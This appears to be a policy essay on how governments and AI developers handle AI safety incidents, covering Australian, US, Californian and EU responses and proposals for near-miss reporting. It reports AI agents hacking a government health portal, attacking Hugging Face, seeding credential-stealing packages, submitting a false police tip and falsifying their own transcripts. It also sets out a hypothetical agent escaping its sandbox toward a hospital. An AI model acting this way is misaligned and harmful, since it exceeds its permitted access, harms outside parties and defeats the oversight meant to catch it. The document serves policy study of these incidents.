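OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of its agents' past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

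| Stage | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | A legal deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A direct line to senior officials |

Australia already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, and the government had still taken nine days to pass the message on, the prime minister's office would have heard by about 24 August instead of 19 September. That would still have been 66 days after the breach. Most of the delay probably came from OpenAI not knowing what its agent had done, which a notification deadline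 would not have fixed.

OpenAI's slowness after it found out about the breach is harder to excuse. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that staff had thought of the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon conceded it would have been better to tell government officials directly. When the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and discuss working together, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks, although Altman may not have.

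### The delay and the breach

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "completely unacceptable" and its direct implications "minor". He could reasonably believe both, because the agent had taken little of value but had shown that an AI system given an ordinary research task might hack a government server when it met an obstacle. Slovic would expect a small accident like this to have a high signal value.

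Ministers' anger about the breach is difficult to separate from their anger about the delay. They said in a joint statement that "this incident was unacceptable, the disclosure was inadequate", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Marles also objected to both. The measures they chose are better evidence of what concerned them than these statements are.

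On 24 September, the prime minister's department (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the incident. Three of the review's five subjects were mainly about information: what companies must report, how they should cooperate during an incident, and how government agencies should share what they learn. The other two were whether existing offences and penalties would deter such incidents and how to strengthen the government's own networks.

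It produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November. The government did not publish the findings behind them, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. One recommendation is to consider making AI companies report safety incidents by a fixed deadline. Another is to explore legal protections for those who promptly report incidents and near misses.

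The planned regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that failed to notify the government rapidly, and also on those that neglected security or refused independent checks of their models. Bot Mutiny lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies: rapid notification, maintaining and publishing a safety framework, security, risk management, independent evaluation, and keeping up with changing standards. If OpenAI had telephoned the government in August, ministers would have had less reason to penalise late reports, but nearly as much reason to want the other duties.

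The proposed "failure to prevent" offence also mainly concerns the breach. A company could commit it by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. Prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would matter here because OpenAI says the hacking was unintentional. Reporting the harm quickly would not undo a failure to prevent it. Prosecutors might even use a record of near misses to show that the company knew which steps were needed.

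So far the government has only agreed to consider this offence. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes criminal law reform as a response to "serious misconduct". Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks that is too lenient, since "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". He wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because, in his view, they are too rich for fines to matter.

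The government also looked at its own mistakes, ordering departments at the end of September to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The review fits the cause well, because a criminal could also have found the weakness that an AI agent found while researching medical spending.

### Rules that were already coming

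Australia was moving towards AI regulation before ministers knew about the breach. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. By July the government had announced an Office of AI and national AI standards. The agent had already broken into the Medicare portal, but apparently even OpenAI had not noticed, so the breach cannot have caused the announcement.

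The breach may have affected what goes into the law more than whether there will be one. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) describes a July plan that emphasised artists' rights and data centres. In November, ministers emphasised security and incident reporting. They plan to introduce the bill in 2027, as part of AI legislation they were already preparing.

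Before the OpenAI data breach, 64 percent of Australians already thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, according to a June poll by the Lowy Institute (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). Ministers used the breach to support a position they already held, citing it when Australia joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier AI.

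Others used the breach to promote older causes. A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, sent Albanese its early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety, which would address the breach directly. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. In the same letter, the committee asked for a review of copyright, which is unrelated to an agent hacking a website.

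The breach could also affect data centre approvals. A Reuters story in The Straits Times suggested that planners might give more weight to whether AI companies benefit the communities they build in. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships in large Australian data centres that were awaiting approval. A state legislator who chairs an inquiry into data centres said planners should consider the technology's social harms. If planners blocked Anthropic's project because of what OpenAI's agent did, the decision would fail the scope test.

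Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said at an online event that White describes that AI companies calling for more rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", and that existing cybersecurity frameworks are directly relevant to frontier developers. If she is right, some of the new duties may add paperwork without adding much protection. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that reporting their agents' breaches was currently voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

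Australia's response so far seems proportionate, though most of it is still a plan. Mandatory reporting addresses the 29 days or more that OpenAI spent deciding whom to tell and how. Security controls and independent tests address the more important problem, that OpenAI's agent ignored the limits on its access and nobody stopped it. The criminal offence is the part most likely to go too far, which would happen if courts interpreted "reasonable steps" so strictly that no developer could be confident of having taken them. Ministers who call an incident minor and then propose a new criminal offence might be overreacting deliberately, or they might believe that the next breach will be worse.

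### Anthropic's false tip

On 30 July, according to Sibenco, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests, after being given internet access by mistake. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

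In one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", the word Albanese had used about OpenAI.

Officials appear to have done little more than complain. Anthropic voluntarily suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it described the impact of the incidents as minimal. The suspension may have reduced the pressure for an official response, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory of self-regulation would predict. But the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November still used the false tip as evidence.

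These cases do not show that Anthropic's report earned it milder treatment than OpenAI received in Australia. Anthropic's incident, a false tip that nobody acted on, was less serious than OpenAI's, which involved running commands on a government server. The city police department in Anthropic's case also had no power to write a national AI law. Both companies were slow to report, with Anthropic's delay lasting about two months.

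### Why Anthropic had to withdraw two models

The Trump administration took office opposed to AI regulation and rescinded several of its predecessor's requirements. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. Just Security pointed out that the order did not create a licensing system, and that courts would quickly block such a system if it had no statutory basis.

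On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, possibly because a company that cannot reliably tell which of its users are foreign would have to withdraw a model from everyone to obey such a ban. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

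According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the White House reconsidered its hands-off approach because of the models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of Fable to "security fears".

It is much less clear whether Anthropic's disclosures contributed. Developers usually describe a model's dangerous abilities when they release it, so officials may have learned some of what alarmed them from Anthropic. They could also have learned it from their own tests, other companies or using the model. The administration has explained little about how it makes these decisions. In October, Lawfare published an analysis titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, and in November The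 Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

The treatment of OpenAI suggests that officials were responding to what models could do rather than to which company had been most candid. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default". If Anthropic had said less about its models, officials might have taken a few weeks longer to discover what the models could do, but probably not much longer.

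Groups with different politics thought the result looked like licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours technological progress, called it an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. A developer that has seen Anthropic lose two products has a strong incentive to cooperate, whatever the order's terms.

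### Overreaction without an accident

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called these actions an overreaction to predictable safety concerns, according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials' earlier dismissiveness, which had left them without "preparatory work" or the experts they needed. In his view, they had ended up with an opaque system based on "vibes".

This criticism weakens the claim that disclosure leads to measured rules. If the concerns were predictable, officials needed people who could judge the warnings they already had, and time to write a procedure, rather than another warning from a developer. The response fits the pattern Baumgartner describes, in which long neglect is followed by a rush, although this time a new product rather than a disaster set off the rush.

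The opposite view is that the government acted as a safety system should. Supporters of the new approach told reporters that oversight has to keep pace with AI and prevent threats before they emerge. It would be strange to wait for a serious cyberattack before restricting a model that could carry one out. Amodei himself called for the government to have this kind of power the same month.

Whether the withdrawal was worth its cost depends mostly on how likely the two models were to enable a major cyberattack, and nobody has published an estimate of that. Suppose they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a $50 billion attack during the 19 days, and withdrawing them halved that chance. The expected saving would be $25 million, so the withdrawal would not have been worthwhile if it cost Anthropic and its customers $100 million in lost sales and work. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 100, the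 expected saving would be $250 million, well above that cost.

The company that built a model usually knows more than anyone else about how likely it is to enable an attack, so its disclosures could make a restriction more accurate or show that one is needed. Suppose officials assume that every new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack, but a developer's tests put its own model's chance at 1 in 100. If the developer disclosed this result, it would lose its product, and that would be the right decision. To remove the temptation to hide such results, the government would have to require similar tests from all developers or run its own.

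The scope test counts against the June action. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since American criminals could misuse it and foreign security researchers would use it to repair software. A narrower measure might have limited the models' hacking abilities or restricted them to vetted users. The government's reason for restoring the models would also help to settle the question. If Anthropic had added safeguards by 1 July, the pause may have worked as intended, but if officials had only changed their minds, it achieved much less.

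The uncertainty also hurt companies that never faced an order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. RANE warned that limiting American models could help Chinese competitors. Officials would have reduced this harm by publishing a standard beforehand, even a strict one, because developers could have tested their models against it before announcing a release.

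Officials were probably right to examine the models before allowing unrestricted use, but the method they chose was probably broader than necessary. On the available evidence, the withdrawal was a mild and short-lived overreaction, although secret intelligence about a planned attack could reverse that judgement.

### The White House accord

The White House took a gentler approach after the summer's incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*)

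Deadlines for the accord were set on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they might check.

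The costs don't make this an overreaction, since large companies can easily afford an auditor and a safety team. It may be too weak. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has some reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditor was, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may suffer only embarrassment. On the other hand, it includes the outside checks that the Responsible Care programme lacked in its early years, and its public deadline makes it easy to see which companies are late.

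The administration took its strictest known action against a frontier developer before the summer's incidents became public, and a voluntary agreement came after them. If accidents were the main cause of harsh regulation, one would expect the opposite order. Officials may have been stricter in June because they were worried about criminals and foreign governments using a powerful model, a familiar kind of security threat. The agents that escaped during the summer had no such users behind them and did little harm.

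## What AI disclosure rules require and what they could borrow

Much of what officials learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union also require frontier developers to report some failures, but mostly ones that have already caused serious harm. These laws largely exclude near misses, although reports of them could give officials a more accurate idea of a danger before an accident.

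### The rules today

The table compares the laws with the voluntary framework that OpenAI adopted in September 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (Illinois shares the definition) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds | "Serious incidents", including serious cybersecurity breaches | Notable cases of misalignment |
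| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As in California | Unclear | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Varies with the investigation |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | An office in the state's financial regulator | European AI Office | The public |
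| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals | The office's annual report | No routine publication | Reports on individual cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | None |

The three American states define a reportable incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). An earlier version of New York's law used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopted California's wording instead, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). New York set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes as tighter than most European guidance. A shared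 definition makes compliance cheaper, but any gap in California's definition is also in the other two states' definitions.

The European definition has a different weakness. Legislators wrote it for AI systems with a particular use, then applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds them too, but neither document binds the courts.

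OpenAI signed the code and told the European AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. But it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Its agents' takeover of a German wiki is not clearly either a security breach or serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Act's coverage is also clear only for models on the European market, so it might not reach an accident involving a purely internal model.

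When Europe's rules do apply, officials learn more than they would in California. A company that has signed the code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and what it has done since (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers the most events and is the only one of these arrangements that routinely publishes individual cases. Any employee can flag a case, even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern. Staff then class it as ready to disclose or as needing a small or large investigation. OpenAI can publish a case before it has fully explained the behaviour or found a complete fix. But it may take longer to publish cases that involve outsiders or complicated security problems,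 which are often the ones governments most need to know about.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The clause on stolen or altered models applies when someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury. If foreign spies copied a model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would not have to report the theft to California.

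The clause on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury. The law does not say what loss of control means.

The clause on catastrophic harm depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. As LawAI reads the clause, developers need to report only harm on that scale, so it would not cover a cyberattack that did $900 million in damage and injured nobody.

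Only the clause on deception can apply before a model has harmed anyone. It requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this last condition is the hardest to meet. They also point out that a developer often cannot tell whether an event meets these conditions without the kind of information that reporting is supposed to produce.

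Legislators narrowed the law to address opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. These changes made the law cheaper to follow but removed many of the early warnings that could help legislators respond well to an accident. California began to reconsider after the Hugging Face break-in, which arguably fell outside the law's definition of an incident. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to recommend a new definition that would include similar losses of control.

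Even when an incident qualifies, the report can be very short. It must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Follow-up reports are optional. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of its revenue.

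Californians can normally request government documents under the state's Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and they argued that publishing the reports might endanger people or make it harder to deal with an incident. The concern is sensible because an explanation of how an agent escaped might help someone else's agent do the same.

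But the exemption covers the whole report, and it continues after the developer has fixed the problem. By contrast, SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish, provided they describe and justify what they removed and keep the originals for five years. Legislators could have applied the same rule to incident reports after a delay, which would have protected the dangerous details and let the public learn from the rest.

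### One near miss under two systems

Suppose that on 1 March, during a developer's internal test, an AI agent exploits a flaw in the software that isolates it from the internet and tries to reach a hospital's computers. A firewall that someone happened to switch on the day before blocks the connection. An engineer discovers the attempt on 3 March. Three other developers use the same isolation software.

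Under SB 53, the developer probably has no duty to report this. Nobody stole the model or was harmed, and the clause on deception does not apply because the agent did not try to hide that it was exploiting the flaw. Large developers must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attempt might appear there, but only if the developer had assessed that kind of risk. The law does not authorise the state to pass these summaries to other developers.

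If the agent had disguised its traffic as a routine software update, the developer might report the incident as a precaution, and would have until 18 March to do so.

In an aviation-style system, reports would go to a body with no power to punish anyone, as pilots' reports go to NASA. The engineer would report the attempt by 13 March, within ten days of discovering it. An analyst would call for more detail, remove the names, and warn the other developers.

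| Who learns of it | SB 53, no duty to report | SB 53, developer reports | Aviation-style system |
|---|---|---|---|
| State officials | Perhaps from a quarterly summary | By 18 March, in a short statement | In late March, in detail but without names |
| The other three developers | Nothing | Nothing | In late March, with advice on a fix |
| The public | Nothing | Part of a yearly total, the following year | An anonymous account some months later |

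Suppose that in June one of the other developers has a serious accident because of the same flaw. Under SB 53, legislators would probably hear of the flaw for the first time, and would not know whether other companies' agents were about to escape too. Under the aviation-style system, the developer would probably have fixed the flaw in March. If it had ignored the warning, officials would know that a fix existed and that its competitors had used it. The public would be about as shocked as under SB 53, but officials could make the fix compulsory and penalise that one company.

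### Reporting near misses

LawAI recommends that California make developers report certain events whether or not they cause harm. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model. Developers can observe these events, so they would not have to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. They would also report other near misses that they considered important to public safety. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, since they could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

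*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to help by having companies disclose what they know and government verify it, which would produce evidence for later laws. But it can hardly produce much evidence if developers report only after people have died. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

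The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents leading AI developers, warns that overly broad mandatory reporting could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. Its members would benefit from lighter reporting duties, but the concern is reasonable. Engineers at two companies might stop discussing a strange result freely if their lawyers decided that the conversation could reveal a reportable event.

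Officials might also receive more reports than they can use. If ten developers each reported 20 near misses a week, California would receive 10,400 reports a year. Reading them at two hours each would take about 12 full-time analysts, whom the state could easily afford. Recognising the few reports that mattered would be harder, and getting a busy legislator to read one would be harder still.

Governments have little experience to draw on. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses, although established high-risk industries have such systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

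Disclosure rules would probably work best if they required developers to report a few specified types of observable events and left all other reporting voluntary. Developers would still decide which minor near misses to share, but they would have to report an escape even if nobody was hurt.

### Who should receive the reports

Pilots report safety incidents to NASA because it cannot punish them, and AI developers might be similarly frank with a neutral body. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub for reporting AI incidents, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards but does not fine AI companies.

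California's arrangement is only partly neutral. The Office of Emergency Services cannot fine developers, but the attorney general can sue them for violations and pass incident reports to other agencies. SB 53 does not bar him from using a report as evidence. In Europe, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which enforces the rules. Developers therefore have reason to be careful when reporting embarrassing incidents in either place.

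The main argument against a neutral host is that it may learn of a danger but lack the power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena say that if reports stay inside an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits. The host would also need people who understand the reports. NASA already had aviation researchers in 1976, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

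A host could pass on technical findings immediately but keep names confidential except after crimes or serious harm, roughly as NASA does. Regulators could then act on the hazard without punishing whoever reported it. This would probably do more to keep rules proportionate than complete secrecy, which would keep the findings from officials.

### Safe harbour

Suppose a near miss would cost a developer $5 million in lawsuits if it became known, and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering it. If the law required a report and the developer stayed silent, discovery would also bring a $1 million fine. The expected cost of silence is then 20 percent of $6 million, or $1.2 million, while reporting costs the full $5 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not report.

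If a safe harbour reduced the legal cost of a reported near miss to $1 million, reporting would be slightly cheaper than silence. Raising the fine to $25 million would also make reporting cheaper than silence, by raising the expected cost of silence to $6 million. But a large fine works only if outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering the near miss, and many near misses leave no trace outside the company.

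The EU offers only a little protection to companies that report incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by assuming good faith from companies that report all their incidents, and by monitoring them instead of punishing them.

A safe harbour risks protecting negligence. A developer could leave a flaw in its test environment, report every escape and avoid a penalty each time. Aviation rules reduce this risk by excluding deliberate violations and accidents, and by limiting how often a pilot can benefit. An AI law could likewise exclude repeated failures with the same cause. It could also offer only what William Reynard called use immunity, under which officials could not use the report itself against the developer but could still use its logs to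 prove negligence.

A safe harbour could also make the public angrier. If journalists learned after a fatal accident that the company had legal protection for an earlier near miss of the same kind, voters might blame the protection and demand a harsher law. The safe harbour would be easier to defend if it protected only the report, not the conduct.

California could limit what its own officials do with a report, but not what federal prosecutors, other states or the Australian government do with it. A company operating worldwide would therefore still have some reason to disclose little.

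### Exposure data

SB 53 does not require incident reports to include exposure data. OpenAI warns that its published cases do not show how often its models misbehave, so the public cannot tell a rare failure from a common one.

It is unclear whether developers should report escapes per task or per hour. Suppose two companies each had ten escapes last year. One ran a million one-minute tasks, and the other ran 10,000 tasks that took 100 minutes each. The second company had 100 times as many escapes per task but the same number per hour. The hourly rate might be fairer because longer tasks may give an agent more opportunities to escape, but a fast model can do much more in an hour than a slow one.

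Counting incidents is also difficult. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an unsolved question whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. According to LawAI, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the events at Hugging Face, and 700 of them took part in the attack. A company could honestly report this as one incident or as 700.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep usage figures private, because competitors could use them to estimate how much testing a company does or how popular a product is. But rough measures would be better than none. A regulator could require each developer to report its numbers of tasks, tests and hours of agent activity every quarter, separating internal use from customers' use. Comparisons between companies would be unreliable at first, but a sharp rise in one company's rate of escapes would still be informative if the company had counted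 escapes the same way throughout.

### Investigating before legislating

When a plane crashes, dedicated investigators look for the cause. LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to have similar powers over AI incidents, so that it could demand records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* reports that the Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people in policy work, has proposed a standard investigation process for Utah.

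Investigators would need more than the short statement SB 53 requires. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information for investigators as well as file reports. It discusses how an agent's tools and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes down as it works, can help explain an incident. In one of its examples, an agent made unintended changes to a user's computer that left it unusable. Someone who saw only the broken computer might blame the hardware, but the agent's commands would show what had happened.

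These records can also be unreliable. According to LawAI, some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts. Developers would therefore need to keep logs that agents cannot alter, and LawAI proposes requiring them to preserve the evidence for five years.

An investigation helps legislators match a rule to the cause of an incident, but they may ignore its findings, as Germany's parliament did with those of the country's reactor safety commission after Fukushima. Investigations also take time, often more than a year for the NTSB. In the meantime, the same danger may cause another accident, or the public may lose interest and lobbyists may regain their influence.

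The NTSB reduces this problem by publishing preliminary facts, usually within about a month. A similar timetable for AI would let a government restrict the system involved immediately, publish the basic facts within 30 days, and wait for the full findings before writing permanent rules for everyone. Waiting for the full findings before doing anything would be reckless if other systems had the same flaw.

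### Agreeing on the response in advance

Officials could decide before an accident how they will respond to one. For example, they might require a report and a fix after an escape that the developer stopped internally. After an attack on an outside company, they might suspend the kind of test that led to it until an independent expert had checked the safeguards. After a serious injury, they might suspend the model itself.

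Such a plan would help officials who want to be moderate. A minister who suspends one type of test could point to it instead of explaining to frightened voters why he did not ban everything. The plan would also give a leader who wants to look resolute something visible to do immediately. Developers would benefit too, because they would know in advance what consequences they would face after a failure.

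SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but these company plans do not commit the government to anything. The emergency shutdown power that the Governor of California proposed in November is most likely to be proportionate if the law specifies beforehand which events justify it and who must approve it. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for the most serious risks, with options to reduce what a system can do, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

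The main objection to a fixed plan is that nobody can foresee every accident. Wei and Heim note that models may develop unexpected abilities after release and cause unforeseen kinds of incident. The plan might then require too little, or force officials to suspend a model over something trivial. To avoid the stricter step, companies might also describe an attack on an outsider as an internal failure. Officials would therefore need some discretion to depart from the plan, perhaps on condition that they publish their reasons.

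A plan also cannot stop a legislature from passing a harsher law. It would mostly affect the first few weeks, when officials know least and voters are most alarmed. That is still useful because many of the worst decisions happen then.

### Expiry and review

An expiry clause makes an emergency rule lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters then can't keep a bad rule just by blocking a vote, so a temporary overreaction is less likely to become a policy bubble. The 2010 ban on deepwater drilling, for example, had a six-month limit and ended slightly early.

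But legislators may renew a rule without much thought. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it made 16 surveillance provisions temporary, then made 14 permanent in 2006. A useful rule may also expire at a bad time. If John Coffee is right that industries have the most influence when the public is not paying attention, lobbyists will find it easiest to defeat a safety rule several quiet years after an accident.

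These objections matter less for an emergency ban than for a duty to report. A ban can do great damage if it lasts too long, while reporting is a relatively light burden and produces the evidence legislators need to decide what else to keep. A six-month limit would therefore suit the ban, and regular reviews would suit the reporting duty.

SB 53 has no expiry clause. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that has caused the most trouble so far.

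LawAI proposes letting the Office of Emergency Services add kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. Arnold and Llerena note that some events may become less important to report once people understand them well, so officials should be able to remove categories too. The law would then be less likely to keep requiring reports that nobody reads.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

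The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who wrote it. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a report about an unusual unreleased model might identify its maker to every competitor. Even California's anonymised yearly totals could reveal a company if only one had a serious incident. The nuclear industry's closed peer reviews may be a better example to follow than NASA's database, because they do not depend on anonymity, but they worked best when the operators also feared the regulator.

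Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because reporting can protect their licences. An engineer at an AI company rarely faces a fine for an agent's behaviour, and the company usually decides whether to tell anyone. Some near misses will reach officials only if employees can report them safely. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those teams who noticed an escape might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the new protections before passing the bill. Anyone can submit a confidential report through the website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, but the state does not have to review reports from the public.

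Models also change much faster than planes. An airliner may fly for 30 years with the same basic design, while a developer may replace its best model within months. By the time regulators have enough reports to understand how one model behaves, most customers may be using another. A long record of safe use would then be weaker evidence about the current model than about a plane. Developers reuse test environments, passwords and monitoring with new models, so lessons about those should last longer, and regulators might learn more from reports about them.

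Secrecy is harder to avoid with AI than with aviation, because an account of how an agent broke into a server may be very useful to criminals, while a pilot's account of misreading a chart is of little use to them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a compulsory reporting system that treats frontier AI as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some biological research. Under such a system, a government agency would have good reason to keep many reports confidential.

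Cybersecurity offers a compromise that aviation does not. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately, then publish the details after a fix is available or after a deadline such as 90 days. AI developers could treat near misses the same way, notifying regulators and other affected developers immediately and the public later. But if a serious accident happened on day 60, the public would learn that several companies and the government had known of the flaw for two months, and might be angrier than if nobody had known.
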